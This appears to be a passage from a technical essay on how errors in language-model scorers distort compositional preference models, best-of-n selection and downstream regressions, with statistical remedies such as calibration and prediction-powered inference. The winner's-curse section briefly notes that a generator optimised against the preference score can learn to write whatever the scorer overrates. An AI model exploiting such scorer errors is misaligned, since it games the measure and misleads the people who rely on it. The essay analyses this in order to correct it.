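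Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives a version of the formula for two measurements with unequal reliabilities. He also reports the counter-argument that differences can be reliable enough if the measurements are reliable and the real differences are large. That probably describes much of the CPM experiments, where a weak generator produced both full answers and one-word fragments. A better generator would write more similar replies. If $r$ rose to 0.7 while $\rho$ stayed at 0.8, the reliability of the difference would fall to 0.33, even with the same scorer.

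Some errors shift both replies' scores equally, so they cancel in the difference. For example, if such shifts from the prompt's wording account for half of the error variance, the reliability of the difference in the first example is 0.8 instead of 0.6. A developer has to calculate the reliability of the difference from pairs of replies to the same query, because the reliability of single scores doesn't determine it.

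### How random error shrinks a weight

The same errors are present when the model learns its weights. Take a single feature, and let $d_\tau$ be the true difference between two replies and $d_X = d_\tau + d_e$ the difference in their scores. In ordinary linear regression, the fitted weight is the covariance between the feature and the outcome $Y$, divided by the variance of the feature. Random error adds nothing to the covariance but does add to the variance:

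$$\hat{w} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y, d_X)}{\operatorname{Var}(d_X)} = w\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d_\tau)}{\operatorname{Var}(d_\tau) + \operatorname{Var}(d_e)} = w\,\rho_D.$$

This shrinkage is called *attenuation*. Go and colleagues fit their weights to differences, so the reliability of the difference determines the amount of shrinkage. With $\rho_D = 0.6$, a true weight of 0.30 is estimated as 0.18. Someone who used the scores' own reliability of 0.8 would expect 0.24.

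The linear formula is only approximate for logistic regression, which CPMs use. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains that the approximation works when the effect is small to moderate or the error is small. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) describes a refinement for larger effects. For a weight of 0.30, the refinement changes the result by less than 1%, so the linear formula is good enough for the small weights in a CPM.

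A shrunken weight is still right for prediction, as long as new scores are as noisy as the training scores. A one-point lead in noisy scores is weaker evidence than a true one-point lead, and the smaller weight accounts for that. But the weight understates how much people care about the feature, and it becomes wrong for prediction if the noise changes after the fit. Suppose a developer fits the model to single scores and later averages four independent scores per feature. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of the difference rises from 0.6 to 0.86. The weight should then be 0.26, but the model still uses 0.18.

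### How weight moves between features

With several overlapping features, some of the weight that a noisy feature loses goes to features that correlate with it. In the linear case, the fitted weights are

$$\hat{w} = (\Sigma_\tau + \Sigma_e)^{-1}\,\Sigma_\tau\, w,$$

where $\Sigma_\tau$ contains the variances and covariances of the true differences, and $\Sigma_e$ those of the errors. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) derives a version of this formula for features that are all equally noisy.

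Suppose people care equally about two features, with true weights of 0.30 each. The true differences have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The measured differences have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, which means error variances of 0.11 and 0.67. The fitted weights then solve two equations:

$$1.11\,\hat{w}_1 + 0.8\,\hat{w}_2 = 0.54,$$
$$0.8\,\hat{w}_1 + 1.67\,\hat{w}_2 = 0.54.$$

The numbers on the left are the variances and the covariance of the measured features. Each number on the right is a feature's covariance with the outcome, $0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.30$. The solution is 0.39 for the first feature and 0.14 for the second. The next table compares this solution with two other cases that have the same reliabilities.

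| True correlation | True weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.27 and 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.39 and 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0 and 0.30 | 0.13 and 0.12 |

If the features are uncorrelated, each weight shrinks to its true value times the reliability of that feature's score. If they are correlated, the well-measured feature's weight rises above its true value and the noisy feature's weight shrinks further. In the last row, people don't care about the first feature, but it still gets about as much weight as the second. The first feature's score correlates with the true level of the second feature almost as strongly as the second feature's own noisy score does (0.76 versus 0.77).

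The sum of the two weights changes much less than how it is divided between the features. In the second row, the weights add up to 0.52 instead of 0.60, so the prediction is still sensible for two replies that differ equally on both features. The errors mostly distort the explanation, but they also affect predictions for replies that score high on one feature and low on the other, such as a detailed but unhelpful reply.

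*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) shows that a noisy predictor's coefficient always shrinks more when the predictor correlates with the others. For a feature with a reliability of 0.6, the shrinkage factor is 0.60 if the feature is uncorrelated with the rest. The factor falls to 0.35 if the feature has a correlation of 0.8 with a perfectly measured one.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) uses a simulation of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths to illustrate how error in measuring one variable can distort the estimated effect of another. Both rise in hot weather, and neither affects the other. Over 120 simulated days, their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40,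 reduced it only to 0.33. When the simulation was repeated 10,000 times, controlling for the heat ratings still produced a spurious link 92% of the time.

More data makes this worse. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a predictor with no effect of its own would appear to have one when it correlates with a predictor that does. With 3,000 observations, correlations of 0.3 and reliabilities of 0.8, this happens 16% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. With 30,000 observations and correlations of only 0.2, it happens 25% of the time. A larger sample makes the estimate of the fitted weight more precise but doesn't correct its bias, so a CPM trained on 20,000 pairs could have small standard errors and still assign weight to the wrong features.

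### When errors are shared or related to the choice

Errors shared by both scores can turn a positive weight negative, which independent errors can't do in a two-feature example like the one above. Suppose detail has a true weight of 0.30 and readability 0.05, and their true levels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2. A general impression, which has no effect on people's choices, adds the same error to both scores, with a variance of 0.5. The fitted weights are then 0.22 for detail and −0.03 for readability. The negative weight on readability subtracts some of the impression from the detail score, but a reader would take it to mean that people dislike readable replies.

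*MEBoost* (2017) states that in linear regression with several predictors, measurement error can raise a coefficient, lower it or change its sign, and that error in one predictor can bias the coefficients of others measured without error. Keogh and White reach a similar conclusion for logistic regression.

The impression may also affect people's choices, and then the error can inflate a weight. Suppose the factuality score is $X = \tau + b$, where $\tau$ is real accuracy and $b$ is how convincing the reply sounds, and the two are independent. If people's choices depend on accuracy with weight $\beta$ and on sounding convincing with weight $\gamma$, the fitted weight in the linear case is

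$$\hat{w} = \frac{\beta \operatorname{Var}(\tau) + \gamma \operatorname{Var}(b)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tau) + \operatorname{Var}(b)}.$$

The weight on "factuality" is an average of the two effects, weighted by their variances. If people ignore accuracy ($\beta = 0$), the other effect $\gamma$ is 0.40, and the variances are equal, "factuality" still gets a weight of 0.20. More preference data would not reveal the mistake.

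### Regressions with model-generated scores

Social scientists have the same problem when they use a language model to label texts and then put the labels into a regression. Several papers from 2026 examine it.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that ignoring label errors can bias a regression even when more than 90% of the labels are correct. For example, if 10% of texts have some property and a model correctly labels 90% of the texts with the property and 90% of those without it, half of its positive labels are false. If the errors are otherwise unrelated to the outcome, the effect estimated by a linear regression on these labels is only 49% of the true effect.

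Language models' errors are often not random in the way attenuation requires. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) argues that they depend on observable characteristics of the texts and the research design, so they can bias a coefficient in any direction and even reverse its sign. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model scores one group slightly too high and another too low by the same amount. If each error is half a point, the errors average zero across the dataset, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by a full point.

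Different models make different errors, so the choice of model can change the result. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes that choice as an implicit choice of an error profile. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares the coefficients from several models with a benchmark based on human labels, using data from three earlier studies:

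- In the first, generative models distorted the estimates and one coefficient changed sign, while a fine-tuned encoder (a smaller type of model trained on labelled texts) stayed close to the benchmark.
- In the second, the best generative model followed the benchmark closely, and the encoder and the other generative models overstated the effect.
- In the third, the encoder and the best generative models were both unbiased, but the other generative models again overstated the effect.

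Attenuation alone would bias every coefficient toward zero. Two of the three cases include overstated effects and the other includes a reversed sign, so the scorer's errors must have been related to something else in the regression. The paper also concludes that researchers can't predict what effect a given language model will have. Its regressions predict political outcomes, not preferences between replies, and errors in CPM features may follow a different pattern. But the paper does test whether changing the language model changes a coefficient when the data stay the same, which is the step that matters here.

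### Different weights from the two scorers

Go and colleagues provide one such comparison for CPMs by fitting weights to the scores of both GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL. The two sets of weights differ most on context, readability (0.184 against −0.120) and helpfulness. If weight moves between overlapping features, the two sets should agree better on the totals for groups of similar features than on single weights. The table gives the total of the printed weights in each of six groups.

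| Group of features | GPT-3.5 | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, relevance, intent, context, individual preferences | 0.296 | 0.383 |
| Detail, specificity | 0.329 | 0.350 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability, easy to understand | 0.253 | 0.004 |
| Length in tokens, too long, repetitive | 0.131 | 0.171 |
| Biased | 0.086 | 0.178 |

In the first group, most of GPT-3.5's weight is on helpfulness and almost all of Flan-T5-XL's is on context (0.420), but the totals are fairly close. This would be expected if both models' scores reflect similar information about whether the reply suits the asker, but a different score measures it best for each model. Readability and "easy to understand" don't follow this pattern. Their combined weight is substantial with GPT-3.5 and zero with Flan-T5-XL, so weight shifting between features in this group can't explain the gap.

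The grouping is only suggestive, because groups that agree are easy to find after seeing the weights. Each weight is also per standard deviation of that scorer's own ratings, so the sums are comparable only if the features in a group are about equally correlated under both scorers.

Measurement error is one possible cause of the differences between the two sets of weights. Chance is another, since overlapping features have unstable weights even without measurement error, but its effect is probably too small to explain the differences. With 10,000 training pairs and score differences that have a variance of about 1, the standard error of a weight is roughly 0.02, or about 0.045 if the other features explain 80% of a feature's variance. The gap of 0.304 on readability is almost five times the standard error of a difference between two weights with the larger error. These standard errors are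 estimates, because Go and colleagues don't report any.

The penalty on large weights may also differ, because cross-validation could have picked a different type or strength for each scorer. An $L_1$ penalty tends to put the weight on one of several similar features, while an $L_2$ penalty spreads it across them. Finally, the two scorers may have rated different qualities in response to the same prompts. Flan-T5-XL's "readability" could be a rating of how simple a reply is, and people may dislike simple replies that leave things out. Comparing the two scorers' ratings of the same replies, feature by feature, would help separate these explanations.

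### Selection favours lucky errors

Best-of-$n$ sampling picks the reply with the highest preference score. That reply is usually better than average, but its score also tends to overstate how good it is, because errors that raise a reply's score make it more likely to be picked. Economists and statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the size of the effect for a related problem, in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the version that scores best on a small test. If the true values and the errors are independent and both follow bell curves, then

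$$\text{expected true gain} = \rho \times \text{observed gain}.$$

The gain is the selected candidate's lead over the average candidate, and $\rho$ is the reliability among the candidates in one choice. The rule comes from animal breeding, where it predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage appears in their offspring. Errors that all candidates share don't lower $\rho$, since they can't affect which one is selected. For a CPM, $\rho$ is therefore the reliability of the preference score among replies to the same query.

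The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The table shows the resulting values for a reliability of 0.6, in standard deviations of the observed preference score. The last column shows the values for a perfect scorer choosing from the same replies.

| Number of replies | Observed gain | True gain | Overstatement | True gain with a perfect scorer |
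|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.71 | 1.37 |
| 256 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The last column uses the result from *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) that, for normally distributed quality, the best possible expected gain is the standard deviation of the true quality times the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. A scorer with a reliability of 0.6 achieves 77% of that gain ($\sqrt{0.6}$), so selection with a noisy scorer still works fairly well. The observed score overstates the gain, which makes it a much less trustworthy measure of how well selection worked. This overstatement grows with $n$, even though the true gain keeps rising.

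Hu and Tang tested the rule by selecting the best of four rewritten instructions on one set of test items and measuring its lead on others. Across nine settings, the predicted share of the lead that was real differed from the observed share by an average of 0.064. With only 16 test items, between 1% and 51% of the lead was real. The predictions were too optimistic where a few rewrites were extremely bad, because these raise the variance, and so the apparent reliability, without helping to distinguish the good rewrites from each other. Weak generators that sometimes produce fragments could have the same effect on a CPM.

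Rare, large errors are more dangerous than the bell curve suggests. Suppose a scorer gives top marks to one poor reply in 200. The chance that at least one reply gets top marks by mistake is 8% among 16 replies and 72% among 256, so with 256 replies the selected one is often poor. A generator trained to raise the preference score can also learn to write whatever the scorer overrates.

Scoring the winner again with the same prompt and greedy decoding doesn't reveal the problem, because it gives the same inflated score. Plots of the feature scores don't reveal it either. Go and colleagues plot the feature scores of the selected replies as $n$ rises to see which features drive the optimisation. Detail and consideration of context increase more than readability, and context ends up highest. But these same scores determined which replies were selected, so part of the increase is error, and more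 of that error falls on features with large weights or large scoring errors.

### What the robustness tests can detect

Go and colleagues claim, based on several tests, that CPMs are robust. In the first, they trained two preference models, A and B, on separate halves of the data, 10,000 pairs each. They picked the best of $n$ replies according to A and compared A's score for that reply with B's. The two scores stayed close for CPMs, even with 256 replies when Flan-T5-XL was the scorer, but diverged for the standard model. In another experiment, with training sets of 100 to 10,000 pairs, CPMs were consistent from about 500 pairs on.

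This is good evidence that the fourteen weights don't depend much on which preference data go into the fit, which is how Go and colleagues define robustness here. It says nothing about the scorer's errors. A and B multiply the same feature scores by slightly different weights:

$$R_A(y) - R_B(y) = \sum_c \left(\lambda_c^A - \lambda_c^B\right) r_c(y).$$

The test is easier for CPMs than for the standard model because both CPMs use the same feature scores. If the scorer gives a false reply full marks for factuality, both receive the same wrong number, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. If a CPM had only one feature, A and B would agree almost perfectly whatever it measured, as long as both fits gave it a weight of the same sign, because Go and colleagues rescale each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each copy of the standard model learns from its own half of the data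 what to look for in a reply, so the copies make different errors, which the test can detect.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) makes a similar point about sample splitting. In its example, a model is accurate and calibrated on average and the researcher splits the data properly, but the predicted benefit of the best option is still an illusion. The model has the wrong form, and searching for the best option leads to the region where there are few data and the model is wrong. Splitting protects against chance patterns in one half of the data, but not against an error in the model's form, which is present in both halves. To test the scorer, one could fit A to GPT-3.5's scores and B to Flan-T5-XL's, then check whether A's winners also score well under B.

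The *gold-model* test comes closer to this. Go and colleagues treated the preferences of a reference preference model, a fine-tuned DeBERTa that uses no feature scores, as the truth. They used this gold model to label the training pairs and trained each type of preference model on the labels. They then picked the best of $n$ replies with the learned model and checked whether the gold model's score rose as well. The table gives the rank correlation between the two models' average scores as $n$ increases.

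| Preference model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| CPM, GPT-3.5 as scorer | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| CPM, Flan-T5-XL as scorer | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard preference model | 0.665 | 0.057 |

The gold model doesn't receive the scorer's numbers, so it can give a lower score to a reply that the scorer overrates. The CPMs have a large advantage, especially on SHP, where the gold scores of the standard model's winners showed hardly any consistent improvement. Go and colleagues also report that the gap between the learned score and the gold score was smaller for CPMs at a given $n$.

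The correlations make the result look more precise than it is, though. The learned model's average score always rises with $n$ because that model selects the replies. The rank correlation shows only whether the gold score rises too, not by how much. If the learned score rose by 1 at each step and the gold score by 0.01, the correlation would still be 1. The first row also isn't comparable with the others, because it covers at most 16 replies per query and the others cover up to 256. Selection errors have their greatest effect at large $n$, so the 0.997 comes from the part of the range where they matter less.

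The gold model also has its own biases. If it and the scorer both overrate long or confident replies, they will agree, and the test won't reveal the error. The test measures how well a weighted sum of fourteen scores can approximate one particular DeBERTa model, and people's preferences enter only through that model's training data. The same limitation applies to a related test, in which Go and colleagues selected replies with the reference model and found that the CPMs' scores stayed closer to its scores than the standard model's did.

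Changing the scorer gives the clearest sign that scorer errors reach the preference score. Go and colleagues tested versions of Flan-T5 from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, using the same features and 10,000 training pairs. With larger scorers, the CPM agreed better with the reference model and its selected replies had higher win rates. The regression could choose new weights for each scorer, so it could compensate for leniency or a compressed scale, but it could not recover information that the small scorers' ratings lacked.

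The experiment doesn't show which kind of error became smaller. A larger model may give less noisy scores, apply the feature definitions more accurately or be less affected by a general impression of the reply, and each of these would raise the win rate. The distinction matters for anyone who can't switch to a larger scorer, because averaging more scores per reply would reduce the noise but do little about the other two errors.

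## How scores can be checked and corrected

A developer who can't switch to a better scorer can still average the current one's scores, adjust them to match human ratings, correct the results with a labelled sample, or ask different questions. Each remedy addresses only one kind of error.

### Averaging over wordings and scales

Averaging scores over several wordings of a prompt reduces errors that remain after averaging repeated runs of a single wording. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested this on 2,780 health and life science articles. Gemma3 27b, an open model, rated each article's research quality from one to four stars based on the title and abstract. Each of 58 prompts ran ten times per article.

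Among prompts with the same meaning, the rank correlation with an expert's scores varied from 0.176 to 0.279. In 11 of 15 sets of prompts, ten scores spread over several equivalent wordings agreed better with the expert than ten scores from the best single wording. This comparison favors the single wording, because a developer without human scores can't know which wording is best. The best wording also differed between models, and for a small OpenAI model the order of the prompts from best to worst was almost the reverse of the order for Gemma3. All the human scores came from this one expert, so the results measure agreement with only one person.

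Averaging scores over several runs can rank texts correctly but still give them the wrong scores. The same study illustrates this with four invented articles that deserve 4, 3, 2 and 1 stars. The model's scores over five runs average 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6, which is the correct order but a range of only 0.6 stars instead of 3.

Averaging over rating scales works the same way once the scores are converted to a common range from 0 to 1. A scorer that overuses 8 on a ten-point scale and 4 on a five-point scale makes different rounding errors on each, so averaging breaks some ties. But a badly chosen scale adds error. If a harmless comment gets 0 for toxicity on one scale and the midpoint of a scale centred on zero, which converts to 0.5, the average is 0.25, which is worse than using the first scale alone.

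### Averaging over scorers

Different models should make different mistakes, so a panel of models looks like a remedy for the errors of any one of them. How much it helps depends on the correlation between their errors. If $k$ scorers each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and any two errors correlate at $r$, the error variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right).$$

Adding scorers shrinks only the second term. Dividing $\sigma^2$ by this variance gives $k/(1+(k-1)r)$, the number of independent scorers whose average would have the same variance.

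*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. On one dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On another, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and the best model 84.2%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items in the first dataset.

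Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining mistakes overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of replies from RewardBench. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent scorers. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8, yet its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three (91.5% against 93.3%). On a safety dataset where the leading models had a much smaller advantage, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%), so adding models with more independent errors helps only if they don't make many more errors.

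Both studies used votes rather than ratings, so the correlations for feature scores may differ. The formula also applies to ratings, and the shared part includes anything that all the models learned to overrate.

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide whether to spend it on more wordings, scorers or repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much each contributes to the error in the average safety rating of 141 chatbot responses. Differences between the three scorers accounted for 43.8% of the variance of that average, and the main effect of wording for less than 0.5%. Another 12.4% came from wording affecting the scorers differently. Using three wordings and three scorers instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats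 with the same three scorers cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

This advice applies to averages over many texts, where noise between runs nearly vanishes, not to choosing between two replies. Rewording the prompt can also change how the texts rank without changing their average score, which would explain why wording mattered so much more in the study of research articles.

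### Calibration to human ratings

In the example of the four articles, multiplying the averages 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6 by 5 and subtracting 12 gives the correct ratings. Calibration means fitting a mapping, such as this straight line, to texts that people have rated. It removes leniency and widens a compressed scale, but it multiplies random error by the same factor. With a slope of 5, an error of 0.1 in an average becomes half a star.

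The mapping also introduces errors when it is fitted to few texts. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted one straight line per criterion to a fine-tuned scorer. This lowered the correlation with human ratings when there were fewer than about 40 to 80 human-rated items, and it never helped for one of the two model families.

Correcting scores with a straight line of positive slope leaves the order of texts on a feature unchanged. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) uses a more flexible mapping that can change the order because it combines the answers to several questions.

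1. GPT-3.5 reads a conversation between a user and a technical support assistant and answers nine questions on it, each in a separate call. Eight concern properties such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and one asks for overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4.
2. Software records the probability of every allowed answer, not only the most probable one.
3. A small neural network takes all these probabilities and predicts how a particular person would answer each question. Each layer uses the weights $W + W^a$, where $W$ is the same for everyone and $W^a$ belongs to person $a$.
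4. Training first fits the network to people's answers to all nine questions, then continues with overall satisfaction alone. GPT-3.5 itself stays unchanged.
5. The final prediction is the mean of the predicted distribution.

The training data were 741 sets of ratings that 24 people gave to artificial conversations. For the test, 13 of these people talked to the assistant and rated 223 real conversations.

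| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Typical error (RMSE) | Correlation with the person's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The average training rating, every time | 0.82 | none |
| GPT-3.5's probability-weighted mean | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Calibrated, overall question only | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| Calibrated, nine questions, no personal weights | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| Calibrated, nine questions, personal weights | 0.422 | 0.350 |

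GPT-3.5's own rating was further off than a constant guess, and the full method did much better than either. Much of the improvement depends on the personal weights, which let the network learn that one person rarely gives a 4 and another often does. This helps predict those people's ratings but doesn't help a preference score meant for people in general.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the reported typical error and correlation are inconsistent. Hashemi and colleagues conclude from the typical error that the method explains about three quarters of the variance in human ratings. But those ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.8, and a prediction that correlates with them at 0.35 can't have a typical error below $0.8\sqrt{1-0.35^2} = 0.75$ on the same data. Either the error and the correlation come from different calculations, or one of them is wrong.

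Calibration also can't supply information that the scorer lacks. GPT-3.5's redundancy ratings had a correlation of only 0.030 with people's ratings, and calibration raised it to 0.279. The improvement comes largely from the other eight questions and from each person's rating habits, so the calibrated score helps predict a person's redundancy rating but isn't evidence that GPT-3.5 can detect redundancy.

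*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) keeps the same basic arrangement. It leaves the scorer unchanged, fixes the rubric in advance, fits the mapping on one set of human-rated texts and tests it on a separate set.

### Correcting an average with a labelled sample

For an average over many texts, a developer doesn't need to correct each score. It is enough to know how far the scores are off on average, and a random sample of human ratings can provide that. With $N$ texts in total, $n$ of which also have a human rating $h$ next to the score $s$, the corrected average is

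$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (h_j - s_j).$$

Suppose a scorer gives 10,000 replies an average of 7.4 for readability. People rate 200 randomly chosen replies and give them an average of 6.1, while the scorer gave the same 200 an average of 7.2. The scorer's average is 1.1 points too high on this sample, so the corrected average for all 10,000 replies is $7.4 - 1.1 = 6.3$. The human ratings alone would have given an estimate of 6.1, but the scorer's two averages indicate that the sample was slightly less readable than the whole collection.

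The corrected average is also more precise than the average of the human sample alone if the scores follow the human ratings closely enough. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 2, their average over 200 replies has a standard error of 0.14. If the differences $h - s$ have a standard deviation of 1.5, the corrected average has a standard error of 0.11. Reaching that precision without the scorer would take about 356 human ratings.

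This is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a refinement that multiplies the scorer's contribution by a factor $\lambda$, chosen to keep the variance of the estimate low. For a useless scorer, $\lambda$ is near 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human ratings. With the best $\lambda$ and many unlabelled texts, the variance is lower than with human ratings alone by a fraction $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between scores and human ratings. A scorer with a correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the number of human labels needed by only a quarter.

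The labelled texts used to correct a scorer must come from the same collection as the texts being scored. Fiedler shows how a correction can fail when developers reuse it. He measures how well a scorer tells right answers from wrong ones with Youden's $J$, which is the share of correct answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A perfect scorer has a $J$ of 1, and a coin toss has a $J$ of 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. A common correction divides by $J$, so a small mismatch grows about elevenfold when $J$ is 0.09. Applying the correction for one model's answers to both models produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

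The correction also moves the estimate towards the human ratings, including any mistakes in them. Licht and colleagues looked at pairs of survey answers that a model and the human reference scores put in clearly opposite orders. Four people compared such pairs again and agreed with the model's order in the vast majority of cases. Two of the four had co-written the study, and the pairs were extreme, but the result is a reason to collect more than one human rating per text.

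These methods do not fix the score of any particular text. For example, subtracting 1.1 from the scores of all 16 candidate replies leaves the same reply ranked highest.

### Correcting the weights

The same idea can correct the weights in a compositional preference model. Logistic regression finds the weights $\lambda$ at which the following quantity averages zero over all pairs, leaving out the penalty:

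$$m(d) = \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\cdot d}} - y\right) d.$$

Here $d$ is the list of feature differences between the two replies, and $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first reply and 0 otherwise. Prediction-powered inference computes this average from the scorer's differences $d^S$ on all pairs, then adds the average of $m(d^H) - m(d^S)$ on the pairs whose features people have also rated. The solution approximates the weights that human ratings of every pair would have given.

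For example, suppose an ordinary linear regression has a single feature, whose covariance with the outcome is 0.30, and the scorer's differences have a variance of 1.67. The uncorrected weight is $0.30/1.67 = 0.18$. On the labelled pairs, human ratings give the same covariance but a variance that is 0.67 lower, at 1.00. The corrected weight is therefore $0.30/1.00 = 0.30$, which removes the attenuation. If the human ratings also contain random error, some attenuation remains.

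*Design-based supervised learning* extends this to samples in which some pairs had a better chance of being labelled than others. It replaces each $m(d^S)$ with

$$m(d^S) + \frac{L}{\pi}\left(m(d^H) - m(d^S)\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that the developer picked this pair for labelling, and $L$ is 1 if the pair has labels and 0 if not. The same formula for a single score shows why it works. Take a reply with a score of 7, a human rating of 5 and a 10% chance of being labelled. It counts as $7 + 10\times(5-7) = -13$ if labelled and as 7 if not. Neither number is sensible for that reply, but over repeated samples they average $0.1\times(-13) + 0.9\times 7 = 5$, the human rating.

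The result holds whatever errors the scorer makes, but only if the developer set each pair's chance of being labelled in advance and none of these chances is zero. Someone who labels only the replies that look suspicious, or only those short enough to rate quickly, learns nothing about the scorer's errors on the rest. Small chances also make the estimate noisy, because a few labelled pairs then represent many others.

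*Regression calibration* uses the labelled texts to predict the human rating from the scores, replaces each score with that prediction and refits the weights. In the one-feature example, this multiplies the measured difference by 0.6 and raises the weight from 0.18 to 0.30, so the model's predictions stay the same. The method makes the weight easier to interpret but doesn't make the model more accurate. It also assumes that the scorer's error has no separate connection with people's choices. For example, if the scorer inflates factuality scores for confident replies and people like those replies, the corrected weight is still distorted. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning don't need that assumption.

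These corrected weights describe what people value, but a model that still takes noisy scores as input needs the shrunken weights. Collecting the labels also takes a lot of work, since rating the thirteen prompted features for both replies in 500 pairs requires 13,000 human ratings.

### What to report

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting a corrected estimate with a confidence interval instead of the scorer's raw average, and proposes a way to divide the human labels between types of response to shorten the interval. Fiedler adds that the interval must include the uncertainty from the labelled sample, and that model comparisons should report the scorer's $J$ for each model. When $J$ is low, he advises treating every estimate with more caution rather than looking for a better formula.

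Researchers also need to report the choices they hold fixed, such as the scorer and prompt. Messing found that the usual standard errors, which ignore these two choices, were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. He recommends showing how the result changes with the model and the temperature. Jo and colleagues ask researchers to test alternative rating scales and check that the scores agree with suitable human labels. A correlation can be high even when the scores are far off, so Licht and colleagues recommend reporting the typical size of the error alongside it.

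### Comparing or fine-tuning instead of rating

If a scorer uses a few numbers far too often, a developer can ask it to compare pairs of items instead. Licht and colleagues found that pairwise comparisons did better than ratings that used the model's most probable number, but not better than ratings that used a probability-weighted mean. The table shows rank correlations with human scores for Qwen-2.5-32B and for DeBERTa-v3-large, a much smaller model fine-tuned on human comparisons. The Qwen ratings are weighted means.

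| Method | Immigration fear | Advertisement negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, no examples | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Comparisons, no examples | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Ratings, five examples | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons, five examples | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned, 500 pairs | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned, 2,000 pairs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned, all pairs | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

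Five rated examples helped more than switching from ratings to comparisons. They helped most for immigration fear, raising the correlation from 0.71 to 0.85. Comparisons are still useful when token probabilities are unavailable or when the scorer reasons at length before answering.

Fine-tuning helped most with grandstanding, the property that the prompted model measured worst. Five hundred comparisons were enough for the fine-tuned model to outperform the prompted one on grandstanding, while the other two properties needed more. Fine-tuning on numerical scores required more data than fine-tuning on comparisons. A fine-tuned model learns the property as the labellers judged it, including any halo effects in their judgments.

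### Narrower questions

A scorer that confuses factuality with general quality may do better with more specific questions, which leave less room for a general impression. For example, instead of rating the factuality of the four replies about the *Mona Lisa*, GPT-3.5 could have been asked whether each reply names the right painter and whether it gives the right century. Correct answers would have identified any errors on those two points.

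| Reply | Factuality score | Right painter | Right century | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo, in the Louvre | 10 | yes | not stated | 1 |
| "da Sica", late 18th century | 5 | no | no | 0 |
| Leonardo, in 1853 | 2 | yes | no | 1 |
| Bernini, 16th century | 1 | no | yes | 1 |

The "da Sica" reply now correctly ranks last. But the correct reply ties with two false ones, because it gives no date and the questions don't distinguish an omission from a mistake. Asking whether each statement is free of error would break the tie, but an empty reply would then get full marks. Narrow questions are easier to check, and people can agree on the answers. But someone has to choose the questions, and anything they leave out doesn't affect the score.

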